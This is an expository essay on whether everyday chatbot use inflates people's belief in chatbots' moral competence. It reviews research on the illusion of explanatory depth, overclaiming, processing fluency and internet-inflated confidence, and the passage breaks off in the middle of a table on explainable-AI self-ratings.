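# Does everyday chatbot familiarity inflate belief in machine moral competence?

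## The question and what a yes would require

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, for work and learning. They mostly use it for routine tasks, but some also ask chatbots what is right and wrong. The question is whether the routine use leads people to think too highly of the moral advice.

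Suppose an office worker drafts her emails with a chatbot every day. After a year, she knows that the drafts come out too polite and that they improve if she pastes in an example. She would say she understands how it works. Then she finds out that a friend at the firm has been padding his expense claims, and she asks the chatbot whether to report him. The reply calmly weighs loyalty against honesty and recommends talking to the friend first. She takes this advice seriously. Is she taking it more seriously than it deserves, and if so, did the year of drafting emails contribute?

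Both halves of her story are ordinary. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), email drafting made up about 11% of the conversations in which people used ChatGPT as an assistant, and people also used it as an adviser on matters from health to politics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million Claude conversations and found that in roughly 6%, people sought guidance on what they should do. Ethics was one of nine topics and a fairly small one, since health, careers, relationships and money together made up 76%. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so the expenses question could easily have been counted under careers or relationships. Some people ask for advice far more often. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advisers, 43% used chatbots several times a day and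 45% asked for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users repeatedly asked questions like "am I doing the right thing" and adopted the chatbot's moral verdicts.

### The four links

The suspicion about the office worker is really four claims in a row:

1. **Use raises felt understanding.** Everyday familiarity, meaning experience from ordinary tasks as opposed to study, makes people believe they understand chatbots better.
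2. **Felt understanding outruns real understanding.** Real understanding is how well people can explain a chatbot, predict its behaviour or answer test questions about it. What they feel minus what they can show is the understanding gap.
3. **The gap raises perceived moral competence,** which is how able people believe a chatbot is to judge right and wrong and advise on it.
4. **That perception exceeds what the chatbot merits.**

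To test the claim about use, researchers have to compare the same people before and after a period of use, or assign some people to use a chatbot and others not to. To test for the gap, they have to measure felt understanding and performance on the same scale. If someone predicts that she will get 16 of 20 test questions right and gets 12, the gap is 4. If she only rates her understanding at 5 out of 7, her rating can't be subtracted from her test score. Such gaps would not surprise psychologists, given the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overrate their grasp of how something works until they try to explain it.

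It is not obvious why the gap would raise perceived moral competence, since a mistake about one's own understanding of a machine need not change one's view of its ethics. Plausibly, a person who feels she knows a tool stops noticing when she is asking it for something new. But the gap could also have the opposite effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes some folk theories that inflate chatbots into minds and others that dismiss them as "just autocomplete". A person who is sure of the autocomplete theory also overrates her understanding, but presumably trusts the moral advice *less*. The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the person wrongly believes, not on the gap alone.

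Finding a correlation for each neighbouring pair in the chain would not establish the whole chain either. Suppose use correlates at 0.5 with felt understanding, and felt understanding correlates at 0.5 with perceived moral competence. Both correlations would be respectable in survey research, but the correlation between use and perceived moral competence could still be anything from −0.5 to 1.

### Good advice, moral reasoning, moral agency

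Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to produce judgements that fit the context. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. This sounds more demanding, but they mostly assess reasoning: spotting the relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. Freire and colleagues' definition is more useful for a chatbot that gives advice.

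People may have any of three things in mind when they call a chatbot good at ethics.

*Giving good moral advice* concerns the model's output. If the model suggests talking to the friend first, and that is the wise course, the advice is good even if the model only repeated what advice columns say.

*Reasoning morally* concerns how a system produces its output. In the expenses case, the amount of money and whether a colleague might take the blame are relevant, but the day of the week is not. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing this, distinguishes moral performance (appropriate outputs) from moral competence (appropriate outputs based on the relevant considerations): "You can perform well but not understand" (quoted in UAB Reporter, 2026).

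*Being a moral agent* means acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for what one does. If the advice wrecks the friendship, the office worker can blame herself or perhaps the company, but hardly the chatbot. Freire and colleagues hold that current models lack moral competence in any sense that requires concern for others and responsibility. (They also set apart moral status, the question of whether a thing can itself suffer harm, which has no bearing on whether its advice is any good.)

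So the office worker could be right that the advice is sound but wrong that the chatbot cares what happens to her friend. A survey that asks only whether people "trust AI on moral questions" does not separate such beliefs.

The claim about merit also requires a measure of moral competence, meaning performance on a stated test, and the tests differ. One kind compares a model's reasoning with that of experts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) avoids experts and mostly tests for coherence, for instance whether a verdict stays the same after a rewording that changes nothing morally important. No model it tested was coherent across all three scenarios. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues in the models' favor that a leading expert-based test has underrated them, partly because it gave them a different task from the one it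 gave the human philosophers. If Zhu and Lazar are right, a user can think quite highly of a chatbot's moral reasoning without overrating it.

### What a year of emails reveals about the machine

Developers begin with a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model takes in a stretch of that text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet work well as an assistant.

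Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on sample requests paired with good responses. People then rate its outputs, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards the kind of output the raters preferred. Lin stresses that these steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter to a neutral model. This matters for the expenses case because raters favour answers that strike them as helpful, harmless or honest. Training therefore rewards the measured tone of a good counsellor, and can do so even when the verdict is a bad one.

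The model's weights are already fixed when the office worker opens the chat window. The company has wrapped the model in a product with hidden instructions, filters, and perhaps a search tool. The model produces probabilities, and the software draws one continuation from them. She sees only that continuation, not the others that the same question could have produced. She also does not see the hidden instructions, or whether a given sentence came from a web search or from the weights alone. Lin cites research in which users confused generating text with searching for it, which is understandable because the two look much the same on the screen.

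She can predict which requests will give her a usable email, and predicting behaviour is part of understanding. It is less clear how far that knowledge extends. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people a model's answer to one question and asked whether it changed their expectations about another. They gathered 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, expectations did not change, which is weak evidence against the idea that good emails increase trust in moral advice. But when the stakes were high, the more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because short interactions had left people overconfident. These results apply only loosely to the expenses question because, unlike the questions in the study, it has no single checkable answer.

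A fair test of whether a user really understands chatbots can only cover what people know, such as the stages of training, what a chatbot stores between conversations, and where it tends to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, and public knowledge of how companies build the most advanced ones as limited.

### Calibration and discrimination

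"Trusts it too much" can mean two things. Suppose the office worker asks the chatbot ten factual questions and is 80% confident in each answer, but only six are right.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a user's confidence in a chatbot's answers averages 80% and the answers are right 60% of the time, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports this kind of overconfidence in people who judged chatbot answers to multiple-choice questions.

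Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* describes a simple measure of it, which is average confidence in the right answers minus average confidence in the wrong ones. Hers is 80 − 80 = 0. A colleague who sees the same ten answers might give 90% to the six right ones and 65% to the four wrong ones. His average is (6 × 90 + 4 × 65) / 10 = 80, so he is just as overconfident as she is. But his discrimination is 25 points, so he can use his confidence to pick which answers to double-check.

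Improving one need not improve the other. If the office worker learned to give every answer 60% confidence, her calibration would be perfect, but she still wouldn't know which four answers were wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about models' own confidence, with almost the same numbers. So a year of use might make someone warier of chatbots in general without teaching her which answers to doubt.

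Moral advice poses a further problem because nobody has an authoritative set of correct answers. Researchers can score a user's confidence in the chatbot against the verdicts of some reference group, or against whether the chatbot gives the same verdict twice, but "overconfident" then means overconfident by that standard.

### Four rival views of what use does

**Use inflates belief.** According to the chain, hundreds of decent emails create a general confidence that spreads to ethics, where the user has no grounds for it. If so, people whom researchers assign to use a chatbot should come to rate its moral competence above its measured level, with no gain in discrimination. More specifically, belief should rise most in those with the largest understanding gap, and should drop when they try to explain how a chatbot works and find they can't. Belief could also inflate by a different route.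 Freire and colleagues cite evidence that people attribute more consciousness to language models the more familiar they are with them and the more often they use them. Someone who comes to sense a mind behind the words might trust a chatbot's moral advice even while being modest about her grasp of the mechanism, in which case the understanding gap would not explain the inflation.

**Use teaches people the limits.** On this view, heavy users have seen more failures. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, interviewed a student who relied on ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. If this view is right, people should get better with use at telling good answers from bad, and their belief in the chatbot's competence should fall or at least become more selective. But this depends on users finding out when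 the chatbot is wrong. They can discover a fake reference by looking it up, but if the office worker talks to her friend first, she will never find out what would have happened had she reported him. People could therefore learn a lot from use about how reliable a chatbot's references are while learning almost nothing about its moral competence.

Belief in a chatbot's moral competence may rise with use because use removes an unjustified prejudice. Some people mark advice down merely because a machine produced it (algorithm aversion). If newcomers start out too low, a rise in belief is a correction and should level off near what the chatbot merits. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 participants reported an average trust of 3.57 in AI generally before the study and 3.85 in the particular chatbot after using it. That result fits correction and inflation equally well, since nobody measured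 how much trust the chatbot deserved. The before-and-after comparison is also shaky because the two ratings were of different things.

**People who already trust chatbots use them more.** On this view, trust leads to use, and use doesn't change belief. Frequent AI users in *CompanionSim* (2026) rated chatbots higher on trust and humanlikeness, as this view, inflation and correction all predict. Evidence on whether trust drives use is mixed. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), trust had no significant direct relationship with students' intention to use a chatbot, only an indirect one through how useful and easy to use they found it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people kept coming back even when the chatbot made errors, because they felt it let them do more.

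| View | Heavy users' belief in moral competence, next to light users' | Effect of assigning people to use a chatbot | Match between belief and merit as use grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inflates belief | Higher | Belief rises | Worsens |
| Use teaches the limits | Lower or more selective | Belief falls or becomes more selective | Improves |
| Use removes a prejudice | Higher | Belief rises | Improves |
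| Trusting people use more | Higher | No change | No change |

Three of the four views in the table predict that frequent users will trust chatbots more, which is the easiest prediction to check with a survey. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, frequent users rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.43 out of 5 on average and infrequent users at 2.85. This fits those three views and counts against the view that use teaches limits, without quite ruling it out. Another result from the survey is harder to reconcile with the chain. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than those who said they did not or were unsure (3.06 against 3.35). If feeling that one understands chatbots inflated trust in them, the difference should probably go the other way. But two-thirds of the sample studied computer science, so many of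 those who felt they understood may have been right, and the survey relied on self-reported understanding.

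## False understanding in experiments from before chatbots

The Edinburgh students' self-ratings are weak evidence either way, because people are often wrong about what they understand. Psychologists had shown this in experiments with zippers, finance terms and web searches well before people used chatbots to draft emails. These experiments apply to the office worker only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much better than others.

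### Explaining how a zipper works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, named the illusion of explanatory depth in a 2002 paper. Their participants first learned a seven-point scale of understanding. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a crossbow to illustrate explanations at levels 1, 4 and 7. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they next had to explain four of these in writing, step by step, with a causal chain connecting the steps.

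After each explanation, participants rated themselves again. They then answered a question that experts consider central to the device, gave another rating, read a short expert explanation, and rated themselves a final time. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that in the later ratings participants were judging how much they had really understood at the start.

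Trying to explain a device lowered participants' average rating of their own understanding by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the later steps lowered it further. Ylikoski reports that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. They discovered it by running out of things to write. Nobody had yet pointed out any errors when they gave the rating right after their explanation.

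Ratings hardly fell for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. People who think they know the capital of Peru mostly do know it. Rozenblit and Keil therefore concluded that the illusion was more specific than general overconfidence, and later work supports them. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Making people feel powerful raised their general overconfidence but barely changed the illusion.

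The contrast between procedures and mechanisms matters for the office worker because she has mostly learned procedures in her year of use. She believes that pasting in an example improves the draft, and she is probably right. She is less likely to be right about why it helps.

Using a thing often teaches people something about how it works, but less than one might hope. Rebecca Lawson (2006) asked people to draw a bicycle, or to pick out the correct drawing, and many got the frame, pedals or chain wrong. Some ran the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. Regular cyclists did better than non-cyclists but still made mistakes.

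Rozenblit and Keil had several ideas about why devices invite the illusion, and they carry over to chatbots unevenly. One is that people mistake what they can see for what they know. With a bicycle in front of you, you can work out much of how it moves by looking, and it is easy to believe that you had this in your head all along. In line with this idea, people overrated themselves most on devices with many visible parts for each hidden one. A chatbot has practically no visible parts, so this source of illusion ought to be weak. (Some chatbots now display a summary of their "thinking", which a user could take for a view of the works.)

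The idea about levels of explanation fits chatbots better. A car has brakes, the brakes have pads and lines, and each of these has its own workings. Someone who understands what the brakes are for feels a rush of insight and wrongly assumes that she also understands the levels below. "It has read the internet and predicts the next word" is a good top-level account of a chatbot and gives the same feeling, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot advised the office worker to talk to her friend and not report him.

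Explanations also have no obvious end point, which makes it hard for people to test their own understanding. People seldom have to explain how things work, so they have little record of failing at it. Both reasons apply to the office worker at least as much as to someone with a can opener.

### How much of the drop is an illusion?

The drop in ratings can be explained without false understanding. The most serious such explanation is that people may be rating different things before and after. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" to find out which button to press, not to learn about radio waves. If participants read the opening question that way, a high rating may be quite accurate, and the later, lower rating is an accurate answer to a different question. Silk-Eglit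 and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, likewise argue that ambiguous instructions may produce part of the drop. The crossbow training should have prevented this misreading, but participants may well have forgotten it by the thirtieth household object.

The ambiguity is worse with chatbots, because "How well do you understand ChatGPT?" could easily mean "How good are you at using it?" If the office worker answers 5 out of 7, she may be rating her skill accurately.

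Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Partly through careless guessing, someone might rate her understanding of zippers at 6 and of helicopters at 2, then say 5 and 3 on a second try. Her average would be 4 both times, but in these experiments the average falls. Regression could cause that fall only if the researchers had picked items for their high initial ratings, and anyone proposing this would still have to explain why ratings for facts and procedures do not fall in the same way.

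Something other than explaining also lowers the ratings. In a 2023 study by Meyers and colleagues that Wilson reviews, ratings also fell among participants who only copied out an explanation, though by less than among those who composed one. Reflecting on whether one could give an explanation has a similar, smaller effect. So a researcher who wants to measure the illusion in chatbot users needs a comparison group that does some other writing task. Otherwise she will count as illusion any drop that comes just from rating a second time.

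Wilson's own experiments test how far the loss of confidence spreads. Her participants explained six devices and rated twelve. She expected ratings to fall less for the six they had not explained, as an earlier dissertation had found, but those ratings fell more. This is a bit odd if the drop comes from discovering gaps in one's knowledge of particular devices. It suggests that people also revise their opinion of how well they understand devices in general. In a second experiment, some of the loss of confidence remained a week later, including for devices that were new to the participants, and explaining again lowered ratings by more than it had the first time.

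If the same effect holds for chatbots, people should rate their own understanding lower after having to explain how a chatbot produces an answer. Later studies have tested this prediction with ChatGPT. It could fail because a chatbot differs from a can opener in three ways.

The office worker can ask the chatbot how it works, which she can't do with a can opener, and get a summary of pre-training and post-training in ten seconds. If she remembers the summary, she will write a decent explanation and keep her high rating of her own understanding. But she can recite the stages of training and still have no idea where the chatbot will fail next, so for chatbots the explanation task may miss some of the people who overrate their understanding. Ylikoski notes the reverse case, in which someone can control a thing or predict what it will do without being able to explain it.

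Chatbots also fail in conspicuous ways, and these failures may teach users more about chatbots than a broken zipper teaches its owner about zippers in general. A user who finds an invented reference might learn that the chatbot produces plausible text without checking it, or might conclude only that it is bad at references.

Finally, people may not feel that they understand chatbots in the first place. Someone who rates her understanding at 2 on a scale of 1 to 7 can lower her rating by at most one point. If most users already think they don't know how a chatbot works, they have little false understanding to correct, and the office worker's "I know how it works" would refer to getting good emails out of it.

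### Claiming to know what does not exist

The explanation task reveals false understanding only if people notice that they failed to explain. Another method, which doesn't depend on people noticing, is to ask them whether they know something that the researcher made up.

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) examined false claims of knowledge about personal finance. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of finance and then their knowledge of 15 terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms.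 A follow-up found the same pattern after controlling for how much people actually knew.

Participants who claimed to know made-up terms seem to have believed it. Someone who has just described herself as good with money may not want to admit that she has never heard of annualized credit, so in another experiment the researchers warned some participants beforehand that part of the list was fictitious, which made bluffing risky. Among those who were warned, self-described experts still claimed more knowledge of fake biology terms such as "meta-toxins". They probably took "I know a lot of biology" as a reason to think they had come across a biological-sounding word before.

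These findings are all correlational, and people who feel expert may differ from others in many ways. The geography experiment addressed this by changing how expert people felt. Atir and colleagues gave one group an easy quiz about famous American cities, another a hard quiz about obscure places, and a third no quiz. The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they were then more likely than either other group to say they knew places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The comparison with the no-quiz group shows that the difference did not come entirely from the hard quiz making people modest.

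### Separating knowledge from a tendency to say yes

Counting the real terms that a person claims to recognise is a poor measure of knowledge, since someone who says yes to everything gets full marks. Signal detection theory separates knowledge from the tendency to say yes. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues applied it to overclaiming in 2003, with a questionnaire in which one item in five names something that does not exist.

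A *hit* is saying that one knows a real term, and a *false alarm* is saying that one knows an invented one. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(10%) = −1.28. Two scores follow:

- d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), which measures how well a person tells real terms from invented ones;
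- c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)], which measures how reluctant a person is to say yes. A negative c means that the person says yes readily.

Suppose the office worker and a colleague take such a test on AI terms. She claims to know 90% of the real ones and 40% of the invented ones, while he claims 70% and 10%.

Her d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5, and her c is −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.5. His d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, and his c is −0.5 × (0.52 − 1.28), or about 0.4.

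| | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Colleague | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

A survey that listed only real terms and asked people to tick the ones they knew would put her 20 percentage points above him because she says yes more readily, even though he is better at telling real terms from invented ones. Any survey that measures AI literacy by asking people which concepts they have heard of has this problem, and it can't be corrected afterwards unless the survey included invented items.

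In these terms, the finance result suggests that feeling expert lowers c for a given amount of knowledge. With only three invented terms, though, a person's false-alarm rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%, so researchers have to adjust the extreme scores or use a longer list. Participants in the finance experiment also rated how well they knew each term instead of answering yes or no, so scoring them this way would require a cut-off for which ratings count as yes.

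### A year of emails as an easy quiz

The geography experiment is the older experiment closest to the office worker's situation. A year of decent email drafts is rather like a year-long easy quiz, because she keeps succeeding and comes to think of herself as knowledgeable about chatbots. If the analogy holds, she should be more willing than a newcomer to claim she knows about chatbot features that don't exist, and randomly assigning people to easy or difficult chatbot tasks should change how much they claim to know. These results would be direct evidence that use can raise felt understanding without raising real understanding.

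It is less clear whether the effect would extend to ethics. In another study, Atir and colleagues found that feeling expert in a domain such as biology is associated with overclaiming in that domain specifically. If email and ethics count as separate domains, confidence about email should not carry over to ethics, which would weaken the chain. But the relevant domain may be "what chatbots can do", which includes both. The finance and geography experiments can't show whether users group tasks by topic or by tool, because they involved no tool.

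The quiz analogy also leaves out the chatbot's mistakes. Each geography quiz was easy or hard throughout, but a chatbot may write a good email and then invent a reference. A user who sees both successes and failures might end up close to the people who took no quiz.

The test is also hard to run in practice because AI jargon grows so fast. "Annualized credit" was safely meaningless in 2015, but a made-up AI phrase may already be a product's name, or become one before the study appears. Participants who take the survey at home can also ask a chatbot what the phrase means, and may get a confident definition.

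### Ease, truth and confidence

Smooth prose might have made the office worker trust the advice about her friend even if she had no illusions about how chatbots work. Processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in, affects what they believe. In the classic demonstration, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) had people rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings of the statements repeated in every session rose from one session to the next, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of new statements did not rise.

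Repetition might persuade people for other reasons, for instance because they think they heard the claim from several sources. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) therefore varied only legibility. They showed statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the more legible statements true slightly more often, even though the colour of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

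Ease also affects people's confidence in their own learning. Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel (2008) asked people to study words in large or small type and predict which ones they would remember. People expected to remember more of the large words, but they remembered no more of them than of the small ones.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it more believable even to people who knew enough to reject it. Warning people that some of the statements are false reduces the effect but does not remove it.

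People sometimes stop relying on a feeling of ease when they have another explanation for it. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, although they had come up with half as many examples, because they judged by how easily the examples came to mind, and six are easier to recall than twelve. In a further experiment, the researchers played music and told participants that it would make recall easier or harder. People who could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music stopped relying on that feeling and went by the examples instead.

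Even without prompting, people sometimes discount how easily something comes to mind. Daniel Oppenheimer (2004) asked people which of two surnames, one famous and one not, was more common in the United States. They underestimated how common the famous names were, even though the ease of recalling those names would be expected to produce overestimates. Apparently they saw at once why a name like Bush felt familiar and then corrected too far. So discounting seems to require that a person notices the ease, has an explanation for it unrelated to the question, and thinks of that explanation while making the judgement.

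A chatbot's prose is easy to read on nearly every subject. A human adviser who is out of her depth often hesitates or backtracks, which can warn the listener. The office worker gets the same composed paragraphs about her friend as she would about a late delivery, so she can't tell which answers are good by how easily they read. If she relies on ease anyway, she should be about equally confident in the chatbot's good and bad advice, making her poor at telling them apart as well as overconfident. This would happen even without an understanding gap, since a person could admit that she has no idea how chatbots work and still find the advice convincing because it reads well.

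She could discount the ease if she realized that raters preferred answers that sounded like this and that training made the model produce more of them. But she would have to think of this while reading about her friend, which is a lot to expect.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the laboratory effects carry over. Serra, in *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, questions whether they matter in real classrooms, where the print in a textbook is usually equally legible throughout. The effect also seems to depend on contrast, which is a bigger problem for the chatbot case. When Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2009) gave people lists made up entirely of repeated statements, or entirely of new ones, the repeated statements no longer had an advantage. People seem to notice that something is easy only next to something harder. Somebody who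 reads chatbot answers all day may therefore stop responding to their smoothness, but it would still affect somebody who compares them with a friend's rambling messages. If so, fluency would inflate trust more in occasional users than in heavy ones, the opposite of what the chain predicts. Longer answers can also raise confidence, but that effect has been studied with chatbots themselves and belongs with the evidence on confidence in their answers.

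Making chatbot text harder to read is not a promising remedy. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people did better on trick arithmetic problems printed in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think. Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with many later attempts to repeat it and found no benefit.

### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

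Before chatbots were common, the closest thing psychologists could study was web search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on it. In the basic design, one group used the internet to look up a few questions, such as "How does a zipper work?", and the other group answered them without it. Both groups then rated how well they could explain the answers to other questions, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although their searches had taught them nothing about these questions.

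In some of the experiments, the other group read the same text without searching for it, and the searchers still rated themselves higher, so the effect wasn't just a result of having read good explanations. The researchers also checked whether searchers were rating how well they could explain clouds *with* the internet. They showed people brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which looked most like their own brain when answering such questions. Searchers picked the more active ones, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their own heads. The effect appeared even when the searches failed to turn up an answer.

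In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) again found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations (*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*).

Related findings are mixed. Amanda Ferguson and colleagues (2015) found that people with internet access were less willing to say they knew the answer to a general-knowledge question than people without it. This is compatible with Fisher and colleagues' result, since having the internet at hand while answering is different from having just used it, but it means that the internet does not always make people feel knowledgeable. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce a famous 2011 experiment in which hard trivia questions seemed to make people think of computers. That failure does not refute Fisher and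 colleagues, because the 2011 experiment measured something else, but both studies belong to the same small literature on how the internet changes the way people think about their own memory.

Wilson describes a broader idea that would explain the results of the search experiments, the community-of-knowledge hypothesis. It holds that people do not keep careful track of which knowledge is theirs and which belongs to others they could consult. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016), people rated their own understanding of a made-up phenomenon higher when they read that scientists understood it and that they themselves could access the explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the worry to AI and predicts that such illusions will increase as outside information becomes easier to get.

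The hypothesis leads to two different predictions about chatbots. If the office worker assumes that the engineers know exactly how the chatbot arrives at its answers, she may credit herself with some of their understanding. Telling her that even experts poorly understand the inner workings, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, should then lower her rating of her own understanding. The other prediction concerns the subjects she asks about. After talking with the chatbot about loyalty and honesty, she may feel that she has become better at thinking about such cases herself, which could make her rely on it less the next time.

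Whether chatting inflates confidence as much as searching does depends on why searching inflates it. A person who searches chooses the words, scans the results and picks a page, so the answer can feel like her own work. In a chat, the explanation appears to come from someone else, who addresses her as "you" and may apologise when she corrects a mistake. This should make it easier for her to remember whose knowledge it is. But her questions also shape the answer, and after several exchanges she may find it hard to say which points were hers.

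The search effect did not extend to questions that the internet cannot answer, such as questions about the participant's own past. This limit matters for moral advice, since problems like the office worker's partly involve such questions. A chatbot can supply general considerations about loyalty and honesty, but only she is in a position to know whether her friend would listen and what he was going through when he padded the claims.

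## What users know about chatbots and what they think they know

Asking people to explain how ChatGPT works lowers their opinion of how well they understand it. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, tested this with 170 students in April and May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They excluded computer science majors because they wanted laypeople.

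The students first learned the seven-point scale from the original explanation task, with a bow as the example. They then answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7: how well they understood how ChatGPT works, how likely they were to submit ready-made ChatGPT text as part of a school assignment, and how morally acceptable they found using such text. Next, 80 of them had to explain step by step how ChatGPT produces its responses, including how it selects, verifies and words information. The other 90 read a warning about fraud, made-up sources and the risk of getting caught, adapted from a message that Erasmus University Rotterdam had sent its students. Both groups then answered the three questions again.

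Students initially rated their understanding of ChatGPT at 4.17 on average, just above the middle of the scale. They therefore felt they understood it to some degree, and their ratings had room to fall. Ratings fell among the students who had to explain and rose among those who read the warning, although the warning contained no information about how ChatGPT works.

Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that the students who read the warning may have felt they were supposed to understand more after reading something, or may have taken "understanding" loosely and counted any information about ChatGPT. The other group's explanations lend some support to the loose reading. About 36% of that group described what ChatGPT does or how to use it ("I ask it questions and it answers me") rather than how it works, even though they had practised with the scale only minutes earlier.

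It is harder to say how much of the fall reflects false understanding. The comparison group read instead of writing, and in the older experiments ratings fell a little even when people only copied out an explanation. Elsayed and Verheyen also removed participants who gave empty explanations, such as "I know how it works", and they may have had the most false confidence. Above all, the students decided that they had rated themselves too high, but the study did not test what they knew.

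### Less sure, but just as likely to use it

Before the explanation task and the warning, students who felt they understood ChatGPT better also said they were more likely to submit its text (r = .40). Given the spread of the ratings, students who rated their understanding one point higher rated their likelihood of submitting about half a point higher on average. If felt understanding caused this difference, a one-point drop in students' understanding ratings should have lowered their likelihood ratings by about half a point.

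Explaining lowered students' felt understanding but did not change their average likelihood of use. Across all 170 students, after adjusting for changes in their views on acceptability, a one-point increase in understanding went with a change of −0.01 in likelihood (standard error 0.06). The same adjustment reduces the half-point difference in the starting ratings to about a third of a point, which is still far outside the margin of error. The original correlation therefore probably has another source. Students who use ChatGPT a lot may come to feel that they understand it, or keen students may rate everything about it higher.

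The result has weaknesses. The average likelihood started at only 2.90, so many students had little room to go lower, and people who have just given one answer may want to repeat it a few minutes later. "Use" also meant only handing in ChatGPT's text as one's own work, and a student who would never do that may still ask a chatbot for advice every day.

Students' judgments of how acceptable it is to use ChatGPT's text did not change either. Those judgments were about their own conduct, and someone can consider ChatGPT a wise moral adviser and still think that submitting its essays is cheating. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a loss of felt understanding would lower belief in a chatbot's moral competence. It does give a reason not to assume that it would, because the loss did not change judgments of acceptability, which it could plausibly have affected.

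### Explanations that make people feel they understand

In two earlier experiments, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) combined self-ratings with a test. Their paper, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, belongs to explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to users. Participants played private lenders who saw 16 loan requests, each with a computer's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. An added display coloured each fact about a borrower, such as the number of dependents, according to how much it had raised or lowered the estimate.

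Forty people took part with a moderator watching over video, and 107 took part online on their own. They explored the display, wrote an explanation of how the system made its predictions, took an eight-question test on predicting its output, and then saw their scores. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Average self-rating after | With a moderator | Online, alone |
|---|---|---|
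| Seeing predictions only | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the coloured display | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
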